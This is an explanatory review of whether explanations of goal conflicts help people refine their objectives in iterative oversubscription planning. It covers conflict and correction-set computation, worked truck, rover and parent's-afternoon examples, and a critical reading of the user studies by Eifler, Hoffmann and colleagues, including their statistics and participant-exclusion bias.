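# Do explanations of a planner's behaviour help people refine their objectives? The evidence from user studies

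## How people refine objectives with a planner

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that achieves given goals within given limits. Engineers have used planners for Mars rovers, deliveries and manufacturing.

A planner needs goals before it can start, but people often cannot supply good ones. They want more than their time or money allows, may not know which of their goals conflict, and learn what they care about partly by seeing the available options. Many systems therefore use iterative planning, in which a person inspects a plan, changes the goals or constraints, and has the planner plan again. Objective refinement is the person's part of this process, in which they revise which goals matter, and how much, given what is achievable.

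Some of these systems also provide explanations. When a plan leaves out something the person wanted, the person can ask why and get an answer, for instance that including it would rule out something else. Such answers seem likely to make people better at refining their objectives, and a small body of user studies now provides evidence on whether they do.

### What a planner takes in and returns

The input to a planner lists the facts that hold at the start (the initial state), the available actions, and the goals. Each action has preconditions, effects and usually a cost. The output is a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goals. In classical planning, the oldest form of the problem, the planner must achieve all the goals and tries to keep the total cost of its actions low. If no plan can achieve them all, it returns nothing.

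Some users have more goals than they can achieve. David Smith of NASA's Ames Research Center pointed out in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (2004) that telescopes such as Hubble receive many more observation requests than they can serve, and that a Mars rover has the time and energy to visit only a few of the rocks geologists would like to see. A planner for such work has to pick a worthwhile subset of the goals, a problem researchers call oversubscription planning.

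Domshlak and Mirkis (2015), in *Deterministic Oversubscription Planning as Heuristic Search*, describe oversubscription planning as classical planning with the roles of goal and cost exchanged. A plan must stay within a cost budget, and reaching goals is desirable but no longer compulsory. If a plan π has total cost c(π) and ends in a state of value u, its quality is u when c(π) ≤ b, where b is the budget, and minus infinity otherwise. In their example, a truck starts at A and can drive to B and on to C, and two packages wait at B. Each drive, loading or unloading costs one unit, and each package that arrives at C earns one point. Delivering one package costs four units and delivering both costs six, so with a budget of four the truck can deliver either package but not both.

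Such clashes are easy to see with two packages but hard to see in general, because the resources one goal needs depend on which others the plan pursues. Smith describes a rover with eight units of energy and three possible experiments: a rock sample and an image at one site, and an image at a second site nearby. The rover can do two of them, because the long drive to the first site serves both experiments there, or takes it most of the way to the second site. Someone adding up by hand the energy each experiment needs separately from the starting point (seven, five and five units) would wrongly conclude that the rover can do only one.

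The systems that matter for objective refinement distinguish hard goals from soft goals and leave out u, the function that scores combinations of soft goals. In the version that Eifler and Hoffmann (2020) use in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, every plan must reach the hard goals, while a soft goal is one that the user wants but may give up. A soft goal can concern the course of the plan as well as its end, for example that one package arrives before another. Eifler and Hoffmann leave out u because they assume that the user could not have supplied it, so the user has to choose among the soft goals.

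### Why the goals come late

*Planning as an Iterative Process* (Smith, 2012) argues for this arrangement using the example of the Mars Exploration Rover mission. Each Martian night during the first year of operations, planetary geologists, atmospheric scientists, biologists and engineers met to decide what a rover should do the next day. They wanted to visit different places and take different measurements, and the measurements conflicted. A visible-light image needs good illumination, for example, while an infrared spectrometer needs to be cold and dark. Energy, data storage and communication windows were also limited. The mission had planning software but used it only after the meeting, when a specialist laid out the agreed activities on a timeline and the software filled in details and flagged violations.

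Smith thought that was too late. At the start of the meeting the scientists did not know what was achievable, what their goals should be, or how much each goal was worth relative to the others. They worked this out by proposing and examining options, and a planner could have been useful at that stage. He doubted that interviewing the scientists first would shorten the process. Direct questions would annoy them and take a long time to establish what they wanted, and they might be unaware of some of their preferences or of what those preferences implied. Their preferences also depended on the state of the rover and on the other goals under discussion, and shifted as discoveries came in. But they could look at a plan and object to parts of it, asking to keep some activities, do one before four o'clock and drop another.

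He argued that a planner used in such a meeting has to accept these piecemeal constraints, offer plans that differ in substance, and answer questions. Some questions are easy, such as why a given activity is in the plan. He thought it was harder to answer hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if an activity were delayed until four, and negative ones, such as why the plan left out a particular goal. To answer these, the system has to work out what other plans would have looked like.

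This argument rests on experience rather than measurements, but later work on more ordinary planning suggests the same. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents. They found that constraints and preferences emerged and changed during planning. The agents probed for them and helped clients settle conflicts, while the AI tools that the travellers tried in 2024 often produced an itinerary too quickly. The interviews show that this happens, but not how often, because the sample was small and people spoke largely from memory.

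A traveller may ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but gladly accept a lower rating if the meals cost less than half as much. Taken literally, the request excludes plans that the traveller would like. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents revise such requests by either asking about preferences or showing concrete plans, with the same limit on feedback for both methods. They scored each revised request from 0 to 100, giving credit for allowing acceptable plans and excluding unacceptable ones. In the travel tasks, showing plans scored 9.7 points higher than asking with one model and 11.2 points higher with another.

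The users in that experiment were simulated. Twenty human participants judged a sample of the same choices, and their individual answers agreed with the simulation 76 per cent of the time. The result supports the claim that concrete plans draw out preferences that a request leaves unstated. The more important limitation for objective refinement is that each simulated user's preferences were fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing plans changes what people want.

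### One turn of the loop

*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) describes each iteration of the loop in four steps. First, the user picks some of the soft goals as enforced goals, which the next plan must satisfy. Second, the planner looks for a plan that satisfies these and all the hard goals. Third, the user may ask questions about the result. Fourth, the user picks a new set of enforced goals, which starts the next iteration.

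*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent with three soft goals: go shopping, cook dinner, and take the children to their sports match. Cooking and the match both fall in the evening, when there is time for only one.

Suppose the parent starts by enforcing all three goals, and the planner reports that no plan exists. Almost all of the six planning researchers who tried Eifler and Hoffmann's tool also started with an impossible selection. The parent now knows that she has to give something up, but not what. She asks why there is no plan and learns that cooking and the match exclude each other. This pair is a goal conflict, a minimal set of goals that cannot all be achieved together, although any smaller subset can. Shopping is not part of the conflict, so giving up only shopping would not help. Software can work out such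 conflicts from the task description without knowing which goals she prefers.

On the second turn she enforces the match, and the planner returns a plan that includes it. She asks how she could find time to cook dinner. The system of Fouilhé and colleagues would reply, "You'd need to cancel the sports match." If the plan had also left out shopping and she had asked about that, the answer would have been more encouraging, since shopping fits alongside the match and was missing only because she had not enforced it.

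She may respond to the clash by keeping the match, adding shopping and dropping dinner. She may decide that she would rather cook. Or she may realise that she only wanted everyone to eat together, and replace the cooking goal with one that a ready-made meal could satisfy, if the planner's actions include buying one. In the first case she has learned a fact about her afternoon and acted on priorities she already had, whereas in the other two she has changed what she is asking for.

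With three goals, she could have found the conflict without any explanation by trying the eight possible selections until one worked. The main task that Fouilhé and colleagues gave participants had 19 goals, which makes 524,288 possible selections, too many to try. If explanations of goal conflicts are useful, they should be useful in tasks of that size.

### What it means for an explanation to help

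The claim that the answer about the match helped the parent could mean any of four things, and researchers who report that explanations help do not always mean the same one.

It could mean that she understands the planner better. She knows why her first request failed and could predict that any other request containing both cooking and the match will fail. This doesn't necessarily make her better at planning the afternoon, so Eifler and Hoffmann asked their participants one question about help with planning and another about help with understanding the space of possible plans.

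It could mean that she reaches a better plan under fixed priorities. Fouilhé and colleagues give the match three points, cooking two and shopping one. The best possible afternoon is the match plus shopping, for four points, and the second best is cooking plus shopping, for three. The explanation may help her find the four-point plan sooner, or keep her from settling for three points. Experimenters attach such points, called assigned utilities, to each goal to stand in for the participant's own preferences.

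Or she may notice that the planner's priorities differ from hers. A system that chooses among the goals by itself might rank dinner above the match. If an explanation reveals this ranking, she can object to it and correct it without changing her own priorities.

The last possibility, and the fullest sense of objective refinement, is that she revises her own priorities. At noon she was sure that the match came first, but she is no longer sure after seeing that it rules out the family dinner. Eifler and colleagues note that people may re-evaluate a goal that seemed important once they learn that it excludes many others. Smith expected the same to happen among the rover scientists.

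User studies mostly test understanding, whether people find better plans under fixed priorities, and whether they detect priorities that differ from their own. Whether people revise their own priorities is much harder to test, because there is no correct answer to compare against. If the parent gives up the match, a score can't show whether she has found out what she wants or has just given in. Studies can avoid this problem by assigning participants fixed utilities, but Eifler and Hoffmann admitted that this contradicts their premise that preferences are hard to elicit and to express as a utility function.

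### Reading the numbers

In a randomised comparison, chance decides which participants go into which group, and the groups then get different treatment. Eifler and colleagues, for example, let one group ask the planner questions and gave the other group the same tool without that option. Random assignment tends to even out skill and patience between the groups, so a clear difference in results points to the explanations as the cause. Comparing people who chose to ask many questions with people who asked few doesn't even out these differences, since keen participants may ask more and plan better anyway.

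A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the explanations had no effect. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the explanations had no effect, and Eifler and colleagues define it in a figure caption as "the likelihood of the null hypothesis". A large p-value also does not show that two groups performed equally well, since a small study can easily miss a real difference.

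Zhang and colleagues report a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.0 to 15.0 points for the 9.7-point advantage of showing plans over asking. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value. Zero lies well outside the reported interval, but the true advantage could plausibly be about half the reported figure.

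Rating scales record participants' opinions. Participants rate, say from 1 to 7, how difficult a task was or how helpful they found the explanations. They can rate the explanations as very helpful and still produce plans that are no better than anyone else's.

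## How goal-conflict explanations are computed

In the parent's afternoon, it was easy to see that cooking and the match exclude each other. With a longer list of goals, software has to find such conflicts by working out which selections of soft goals are achievable. A selection is achievable if some plan stays within the budget, reaches all the hard goals and satisfies every soft goal in the selection. Removing goals from an achievable selection leaves it achievable, because the same plan still satisfies the goals that remain.

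### Conflicts and correction sets

Let G be the set of all soft goals, and assume that the hard goals are achievable on their own. A conflict is a set C ⊆ G that is unachievable although every proper subset of C is achievable. A correction set is a set R ⊆ G whose removal leaves an achievable set, G \ R, although removing only part of R would not.

The parent's only conflict, {cooking, match}, gives two correction sets, {cooking} and {match}. The set {shopping, cooking} is not a correction set, because giving up cooking alone resolves the conflict.

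Planning papers usually call a conflict a minimal unsolvable goal subset, or MUGS. The idea is older in constraint solving, where it is usually called a "minimal unsatisfiable subset", as *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems* (2020) notes.

A selection of goals is achievable exactly when it contains no conflict. If it contains a conflict, no plan can satisfy all the goals in that conflict, so no plan can satisfy the whole selection. If a selection is unachievable, we can find a conflict in it by removing goals one at a time, keeping the rest unachievable, until removing any other goal would make the rest achievable. The remaining goals form a conflict.

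The conflicts also determine the correction sets. Removing R works exactly when G \ R contains no conflict, so R must include at least one goal from every conflict. Such a set is called a hitting set of the conflicts. Every goal in a correction set is also needed, so the correction sets are the minimal hitting sets. Software that has the full list of conflicts can therefore derive every correction set without running the planner again.

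### Answering "Why does the plan not satisfy p?"

Earlier proposals answered this question by producing one alternative plan that satisfies p and comparing it with the original. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, objected that the two plans may also differ in ways unrelated to p. They proposed using conflicts instead, because a conflict holds for every possible plan. In their example, a truck has enough fuel to deliver any two of three packages. If the user asks why the plan leaves out the first package, the answer is that delivering it would mean giving up the second or the third. The same conflict explains why a plan might leave out either of the other two.

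To produce such an answer, the software takes the set T of soft goals that the current plan satisfies, adds p, and looks for conflicts inside the enlarged set. Any conflict it finds must contain p, because the plan itself proves that the goals in T are achievable together. The software then reports what remains of each conflict after taking out p:

A(p) = { C \ {p} : C is a conflict and C ⊆ T ∪ {p} }

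If A(p) contains one or more sets of goals, p conflicts with goals the plan already satisfies. To achieve p, the user has to give up at least one goal from each set. If p is unachievable even by itself, A(p) contains the empty set, and giving up other goals will not help.

If A(p) has no members at all, the user can add p without giving anything up, as the parent could with shopping.

In the third case, no plan achieves all the enforced goals, so there is no T to start from. The software then lists the conflicts among the enforced goals, and the correction sets for those goals are the possible repairs.

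A plan often satisfies soft goals that the user did not enforce, and the formula treats these the same as enforced goals. The user may therefore learn that p conflicts with a goal she never asked for. One of the researchers who tried Eifler and Hoffmann's tool wanted answers to mention only enforced goals. *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations* (Schmalz, Groß and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as checking p against the enforced goals only.

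### Eleven properties and ten conflicts

Eifler and Hoffmann's example has two trucks, five packages and a small road map. Each truck has three units of fuel, and each section of road uses one. The user may want any of these properties:

1. Package 0 goes to the blue house.
2. Package 1 goes to the green house.
3. Package 2 goes to the blue house.
4. Package 3 goes to the orange house.
5. Package 4 goes to the post office.
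6. Package 4 goes to the packing station.
7. The red truck does not use the road between the cafe and the packing station.
8. The same truck carries packages 0 and 2.
9. The same truck carries packages 2 and 3.
10. The blue truck visits the cafe.
11. Package 0 arrives before package 1.

The last five concern what happens during the plan. The software tracks them by adding a record to the state, such as whether the red truck has used the road, so that each property becomes a fact about the final state.

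The ten conflicts are {2,6}, {3,8}, {5,6}, {5,7}, {7,8}, {2,4,9}, {3,6,9}, {4,7,9}, {6,8,10} and {4,6,9,10}. The conflict {5,6} is obvious, since package 4 cannot end up in two places. Most of the others are hard to see without working through the routes. Properties 1 and 11 appear in no conflict, so a user who asks why the plan does not satisfy property 11 will always learn that she can add it.

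Suppose she asks why the plan doesn't keep the red truck off the road between the cafe and the packing station (property 7). Eifler and Hoffmann's sample answer uses the conflict {7,8}. If the plan satisfied property 7, packages 0 and 2 could no longer travel in the same truck (property 8). Other conflicts may also apply, depending on the plan. If the plan satisfies properties 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 11, the conflict {5,7} applies too, and she would have to give up both the shared truck and the post office delivery (property 5). The conflict {4,7,9} does not apply, because this plan doesn't satisfy property 9. If she gives up properties 5 and 8 to get property 7, she can also have property 3, which was ruled out only by conflicts involving property 8.

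We can find a correction set for all eleven properties by hand. The five conflicts of two goals form a chain, 2–6–5–7–8–3, in which each neighbouring pair conflicts. Removing 3, 6 and 7 resolves these conflicts and all the larger ones except {2,4,9}, so we also remove 9 and get {3,6,7,9}. All four removals are necessary because {3,8} would remain if we kept 3, {2,6} if we kept 6, {5,7} if we kept 7, and {2,4,9} if we kept 9.

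We could also break the chain by removing 2, 5 and 8. That leaves {3,6,9}, {4,7,9} and {4,6,9,10}, which all contain 9, so {2,5,8,9} is also a correction set. No set of three is a correction set, because the only ones that break the chain are {2,5,8}, {3,6,7}, {5,6,8} and {6,7,8}. The first contains nothing from {3,6,9}, and the other three contain nothing from {2,4,9}.

So no plan satisfies more than seven of the eleven properties. Both corrections keep properties 1, 4, 10 and 11. The first also keeps 2, 5 and 8, and the second also keeps 3, 6 and 7. The conflicts give no reason to prefer one correction to the other, and the software leaves that choice to the user.

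### Why the studies compute conflicts beforehand

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues found conflicts by searching through subsets of the goals, either starting with all the goals and removing some or starting with none and adding some. At each step they ran a planner to test whether a single plan could achieve every goal in the subset. In the worst case, the number of planner runs grows exponentially with the number of goals.

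Much of that work is redundant, because every selection concerns the same trucks and roads. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents methods that explore the reachable states only once. One method keeps a list of the largest achievable selections found so far and skips any state from which the search cannot improve the list. When the search ends, the conflicts are the minimal sets that no selection on the list contains. Another method stores all reachable states in a compact data structure and tests selections against it.

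They tested these methods on 1,517 tasks adapted from planning competitions, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. When the budget was a quarter of the cost of the best known plan for all the goals, the first method found all the conflicts in 1,189 tasks, compared with 1,026 for the best earlier method. When the budget was three quarters of that cost, it did so in only 745, because many more states are reachable.

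Faster search does not reduce the number of conflicts. Suppose the budget allows any ten of 20 goals but never eleven. Every set of eleven is then a conflict (167,960 in total), and every set of ten is a correction set (184,756 in total). Real tasks are usually less symmetrical. The 19-goal afternoon task that Fouilhé and colleagues gave their participants has 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets, and their eight-goal practice task has two conflicts and six correction sets. Even 224 conflicts are far too many to read, so a system has to select the ones relevant to the user's question.

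To answer a single question, the software can turn the goals in the question into hard goals and look for conflicts only among the rest, which takes less computation than preparing answers to every question. For user studies, Eifler and Hoffmann's tool instead fixes the list of goals and computes all the conflicts in advance, so that participants don't have to wait for answers. Schmalz and colleagues point out that the stored conflicts can also replace the planner when the user only wants to know whether a selection of goals is achievable. In their study, checking the stored conflicts took a few seconds, while finding a plan took 25 seconds on average and up to five minutes.

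The drawback is that participants can only choose among goals that the experimenters wrote. Someone who thinks of a new goal while looking at a plan cannot add it, because it may bring new conflicts. The parent who realised that she only wanted everyone to eat together could keep or drop "cook dinner", but not change it. The full version of Eifler and Hoffmann's tool lets users add goals and computes explanations as they work, but the version for studies does not.

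### Approximate conflicts

For large tasks, even computing the conflicts beforehand takes too long. In *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations*, Eifler, Fišer and colleagues (2024) therefore considered only some of the possible plans. They first trained a neural network on tasks from the same domain to act as a policy, a rule that recommends an action in every state. They then searched for conflicts only among plans within a chosen distance r of the policy. The simpler of their two distance measures, which also worked better overall, counts how often a plan departs from the recommended action.

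One example has four goals and three true conflicts: {g1,g2,g3}, {g1,g4} and {g2,g4}. Following the policy strictly leads to a plan that achieves only g2 and g3, so g1 and g4 each look impossible. Allowing one departure from the policy adds more plans, and the computed conflicts become {g1,g2}, {g1,g4} and {g2,g4}. The last two are correct, but {g1,g2} is too strict, because g1 and g2 can both be achieved if the user gives up g3.

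The method misses no true conflicts, but it can report conflicts that do not exist. If no plan at all achieves a set of goals, no plan near the policy does either, so every true conflict contains an approximate one. The paper also claims that every approximate conflict is part of a true one, but this is too strong. If no plan near the policy achieves some goal, that goal will look impossible even if it conflicts with nothing. A reported conflict therefore means that the user must either give something up or let the planner move further from the policy, and she can increase r to find out which.

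Accuracy is measured as the share of all possible selections that the method recognises as achievable. In the example, 9 of the 16 possible selections are actually achievable. The method recognises 4 when it follows the policy strictly and 8 when it allows one departure.

The experiments covered twelve domains, including a new one based on unloading aircraft parts at Airbus. With up to three departures, the method finished at least as many tasks as the exact computation in every domain. A fairer comparison is with an exact search that stops when time runs out and uses what it has found. On tasks small enough for the exact answer to be available, this search approached it faster than the method did in nine of the twelve domains.

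The policy was more useful on larger tasks, where eight domains allowed a comparison. With a budget of half the cost of the best known plan, the methods did not clearly differ. With a budget of three quarters of that cost, at least one of the two distance measures beat the competitor in every domain but one. In four domains, counting departures found on average more than twice the competitor's share of achievable selections after 30 minutes. The true share is unknown for these tasks, so the methods can be compared, but the number of remaining false clashes can't be determined. In most of the twelve domains, some of the test tasks had also been used to train the policy, which may make it look better than it is. The aircraft domain had no such overlap.

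### Why the goals clash

An explanation that lists cooking and the match as conflicting goals leaves out why they conflict. The parent may be short of time, or the car may be short of fuel, and each problem has different remedies. If she doesn't know the reason, she can only drop a goal. Gupta, Genc and O'Sullivan (2022), in *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations*, make the same criticism of constraint solving, where systems often only list constraints to drop. They propose looking for ways to loosen the constraints instead.

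In *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann (2022) explain a conflict between goals in a planning task by finding the smallest relaxations of the task that remove it, as in "if the deadline were an hour later, you could do both". A relaxation is a version of the task in which every plan for the original still works. For example, a rover could start with more energy, or a time window could open earlier or close later.

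In their example, a rover can collect three samples, S0, S1 and S2, but can start uploading data only between times 4 and 6. It cannot upload both S0 and S2. The software tries other windows and tells the user that the conflict disappears if the window opens three units earlier, at 1, or closes one unit later, at 7. A window from 3 to 7 would also work, but the software doesn't report it because closing at 7 is enough. An energy limit can be relaxed in only one direction, so the answer is a single number.

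Finding the conflicts separately for every version of the task is slow, since even the example has 25 possible upload windows. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann developed two faster methods that start with the version with the tightest limits. The first reuses the achievable selections, since they stay achievable under looser limits. The second continues the same search into states that only the looser limits allow.

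Which method is better depends on the constraint. Of 408 tasks with time windows, the second method solved 293 within two hours, compared with 220 for the first and 205 for the obvious approach. Widening a window by one unit usually adds few new states, so there is little left to search. Extra energy permits many more actions, and the first method did best on those tasks, solving 81 of 160, compared with 61 for the obvious approach and 52 for the second method.

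Other researchers explain failure by identifying a necessary step that can't be reached. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) simplifies an unsolvable task until it becomes solvable, for instance by ignoring the rocks in a robot's way. It then looks for a necessary subgoal that can't be reached in the real task. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) similarly looks for a point that every successful plan must pass through but that no plan can reach. These methods may show where a task fails, but they don't show how much extra time or energy would make it solvable.

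A relaxation is most useful when someone can make it. The parent may be able to move dinner back an hour, but probably can't move the match. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann's software does not distinguish between these cases. It searches relaxations that someone has specified beforehand, and the researchers leave automatic identification of the ones that matter to a particular user for future work. Their experiments measured only computation, so they provide no evidence on whether people choose better goals when they also learn why the goals clash.

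## Do people who see goal conflicts find better plans?

Three studies compare people who can ask a planner about goal conflicts with people who use the same planner but cannot ask. Rebecca Eifler and Jörg Hoffmann worked on all three, which used versions of the same web tool. The first study had six participants, the second had 40 for each of three tasks, and the third had at least 100 for each task. In every study, the researchers set how many points each goal was worth, and participants tried to find a plan worth as many points as possible.

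### Six planning researchers

For the 2020 pilot, Eifler and Hoffmann recruited six planning researchers from their own group at Saarland University. All six already knew how the explanations worked, but none had used the tool. They worked on the example with two trucks, five packages and eleven properties. Delivering package 0 was compulsory, each property was worth between one and three points, and the best possible plan was worth 14. Only three of the six could ask why a plan lacked a property. Everyone had at most ten iterations.

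All three people with explanations reached nine points, after an average of 6.3 iterations and four questions. The people without explanations averaged 8.5 points, excluding one of the three, who gave up after five iterations with a low score. With only two people left, the half-point gap between the groups comes from one person missing a single point. Including the third person lowers the average to 7.3, so the exclusion made the explanations look less useful. Exclusions in the later studies may have had the opposite effect.

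The groups differed more in how long they took. Both of the remaining participants without explanations used all ten iterations. People with explanations also chose fewer impossible selections of goals, even though the tool could not yet explain why a selection was impossible. They rated the explanations 3.66 out of 5 for help with both planning and understanding the possible plans. Eifler and Hoffmann called the study preliminary and warned readers to interpret the numbers with care. With three people in each group, one unusually good or impatient participant could have decided the result.

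### Three tasks for crowd workers

The researchers then recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, a 2021 workshop paper by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, reports results for 20 people with explanations and 20 without in each of three tasks. In 2022, Eifler and colleagues reported the larger study, which used the same tasks and aimed for 50 people in each group.

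In Transport, two trucks with limited fuel deliver five packages among nine locations. The task has 15 properties and 37 conflicts. In Parent's Afternoon, a parent tries to fit shopping, sports, the children's activities and a grandmother's errands around opening and pick-up times. It has 13 properties and 25 conflicts. In Rovers, a Mars rover collects images and soil samples and uploads them to a satellite, with limited energy and limited times for uploading. It has 14 properties and 102 conflicts.

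Eifler's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (2025), lists the goals and conflicts in full. It gives 35 conflicts for Parent's Afternoon instead of 25, and 12 properties for Transport instead of 15. On either count, Rovers has by far the most conflicts.

The lists show how an explanation could save work. In Parent's Afternoon, the music lesson and soccer training each conflict with shopping before the parent's sports. If the current plan includes both activities, a participant who asks why it leaves out the early shopping learns from one answer that both would have to be dropped. A participant who cannot ask might drop the music lesson, request a new plan, find that none exists, and only then suspect the soccer training.

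The researchers adjusted the tasks in small trial runs. They wanted most conflicts to involve at least three goals, because people easily spot and remember conflicts between two, and they wanted crowd workers to be able to finish in under an hour without giving up. They found the range between too easy and too hard very narrow. The results therefore come from tasks that the researchers had tuned to give explanations a reasonable chance of helping.

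Participants received £5 and a bonus of up to £2.50. In the 2021 study, reaching 60 per cent of the maximum score earned £1.50, reaching 80 per cent earned £2, and finding the best possible plan earned the full £2.50. A progress bar showed their progress. They read instructions, practised on a small task, worked on the main task for up to 30 minutes, and filled in a questionnaire. They could stop at any time. People in the explanation group had to ask at least one question during practice, but not during the main task.

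The initial participants all did Transport first. The researchers then invited them back for Parent's Afternoon and later for Rovers, and filled the remaining places with newcomers. Returning participants stayed in their original group. About three quarters of participants did at least two tasks, and half did all three.

### Scores over time

In 2021, participants with explanations did clearly better in Parent's Afternoon. In Transport they had higher averages only after 12 minutes, and in Rovers only during the first 21 minutes. Within the explanation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, but none of the correlations (0.30 to 0.33) was significant (p-values from 0.15 to 0.20). Eifler and colleagues still took this as a sign that heavy use of the explanations lowers the risk of ending with a bad plan. It could equally be that keener participants both asked more questions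 and scored higher.

In the 2022 study, researchers tracked the best score each participant had reached by each minute. The average best score was higher with explanations in all three tasks throughout the 30 minutes, but the size and reliability of the difference varied.

The explanation group's lead in average score was significant throughout in Parent's Afternoon (p = 0.01 after 9, 18 and 30 minutes). In Transport, the two groups progressed at a similar rate at first (p = 0.46 after nine minutes). People without explanations then slowed down while the others kept improving, and the difference was significant from 15 minutes onwards. In Rovers, the explanation group improved faster at first, but the others caught up (p = 0.16 after nine minutes, 0.65 after 18 and 0.88 after 30). Comparisons of medians gave similar results in all three tasks.

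Participants who received explanations found better plans in two of the three tasks. Neither the 2022 paper nor the thesis gives the final scores as numbers, so readers can only estimate the size of the advantage from the graphs.

The researchers think the results differed between tasks because Parent's Afternoon had about the right difficulty for crowd workers. In the 2021 study, people without explanations reached 60 per cent of the maximum in Transport after only six minutes, which left less for explanations to add early on. In Rovers, both groups had reached only 80 per cent after half an hour. This account is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. Parent's Afternoon was also the most familiar situation, and Rovers had the most conflicts, which can make answers longer and harder to use. Because the three tasks differed in all these ways, the results can't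 show which difference mattered.

The payments may also have affected the scores. Once participants had 60 per cent of the points, finding the best possible plan earned them only another £1 and could take much longer. Many participants in the 2021 study left at that point, and half of those in the larger study had stopped after about 12 minutes. The scores at 30 minutes therefore partly reflect how long people were willing to keep going. In Transport, according to Eifler, more people in the explanation group kept working for up to 15 minutes. Explanations may have encouraged them to continue by showing what they could still improve, but the group may also have contained more patient people.

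### What participants thought

Participants rated the explanations highly, with an average of 6 out of 7 in each task in the 2022 study and at least 5.5 in 2021. The rating for Rovers was as high as the others, although explanations made no clear difference to the final scores there. The ratings came only from people who had asked at least one question, because the researchers had removed everyone else from the explanation group.

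Both groups rated their satisfaction with their results. Satisfaction was higher with explanations, with p-values of 0.07 in Transport, 0.02 in Parent's Afternoon, 0.31 in Rovers and 0.15 among people returning for Rovers. Only the difference in Parent's Afternoon is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and it would not be significant after a strict correction for four comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.0125.

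Participants also reported how confident they were that they knew which goals could be achieved together. The groups did not clearly differ in any task, with p-values between 0.25 and 0.70. Eifler and colleagues conclude from the higher scores that explanations improved people's understanding of the task, but the study did not test understanding, for example by asking participants to predict whether a new selection of goals was achievable. The confidence question came closest to such a test, though people can understand more without feeling more confident, and nobody in either group knew what the other version of the tool was like. The higher scores show that participants found better selections, but they could have done so by following the answers one at a time, without forming a general picture of the conflicts.

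What people did fits this possibility. They typically asked around one question per plan, often after requesting a few plans first. They asked more often when their selection turned out to be impossible. In Transport, they asked at least one question in 68 per cent of those cases, compared with 53 per cent when the planner had found a plan. The figures were 71 and 51 per cent in Parent's Afternoon and 57 and 51 per cent in Rovers. People seem to have used the explanations largely to repair particular failures, which the researchers in the pilot had also wanted to do, before the tool could help with it.

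About 13 per cent of the explanation group's written answers about strategy mentioned using the questions to understand conflicts, for example to find the goals that clashed most often. A more common approach in both groups was to start with the goals worth the most points.

The explanations were not always clear. Three participants in the 2021 study were unsure whether satisfying one goal meant giving up one of the goals in a conflict or all of them. Giving up one is enough, although the paper gives the answer as all. Other participants wanted the tool to mark the conflicts on the map or to animate the plan.

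People who received no explanations said what they would have liked to ask. In 16 per cent of the answers in the 2022 study, they wanted to know which goals conflict, which suggests that such explanations meet a need people notice for themselves. In 14 per cent, they asked about the rules of the task, such as whether a truck could return by the same road or whether a child could leave a guitar at the music lesson. In 2021, questions about the rules were more common than questions about conflicts. Some people were evidently losing points because they had misunderstood what the actions allowed. Conflict explanations may have helped by correcting the consequences of such mistakes, and clearer instructions might have produced some of the same improvement.

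### The participants who asked nothing

The researchers removed people in either group who had not made a serious attempt at the study. They also removed people in the explanation group who had not asked any questions. People in the other group could not ask questions, so this second rule applied to only one group and could make the groups differ even if the explanations had no effect.

The effect on the groups was large. In 2021, the researchers removed 11 of 50 people from the explanation group, all because they had asked nothing, and 2 of 36 from the other group. Eifler gives the numbers for first-time participants in the larger study:

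| Task | With explanations | Removed | Without explanations | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 66 | 16 | 52 | 2 |
| Parent's Afternoon | 42 | 11 | 14 | 2 |
| Rovers | 31 | 4 | 26 | 1 |

That comes to 22 per cent of newcomers in the explanation group and 5 per cent in the other group. The 2022 paper reports a 25 per cent dropout rate among first-time users and no dropouts among returning users, but the thesis shows two returning users removed from the explanation group in Rovers.

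People who never asked a question may have been less interested in the task. The other group presumably included similar people, but the researchers could not identify them and kept them in. Suppose that a quarter of people in both groups would never ask, that these people score 20 percentage points lower than the rest (an invented figure), and that explanations have no effect. After the removals in Transport, the explanation group contains none of these people, while they still make up about a fifth of the other group. The removals alone would then make the explanation group appear about four percentage points better.

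The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Some people may have asked nothing because they were doing well. One participant in 2021 used the questions only when "lost", and another avoided them as "not a person who would like to ask questions". If the removed people were mostly confident and capable, the explanation group lost some of its best planners, and the true advantage is larger than the reported one. The removed participants' scores would show which explanation is right, but neither the papers nor the thesis reports them.

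The usual remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the explanations. This would keep the groups comparable, but it would measure the effect of offering explanations, not of using them, and people who ignored the offer would probably make the effect look smaller. The data from the 2022 study are public, so others could run this analysis if the files include the people who were removed.

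This problem matters most in the transport task. All of its participants were newcomers, the researchers removed 16 people from one group and 2 from the other, and the advantage appeared only once many people had stopped working. Removing uninterested people only from the explanation group would produce much the same pattern.

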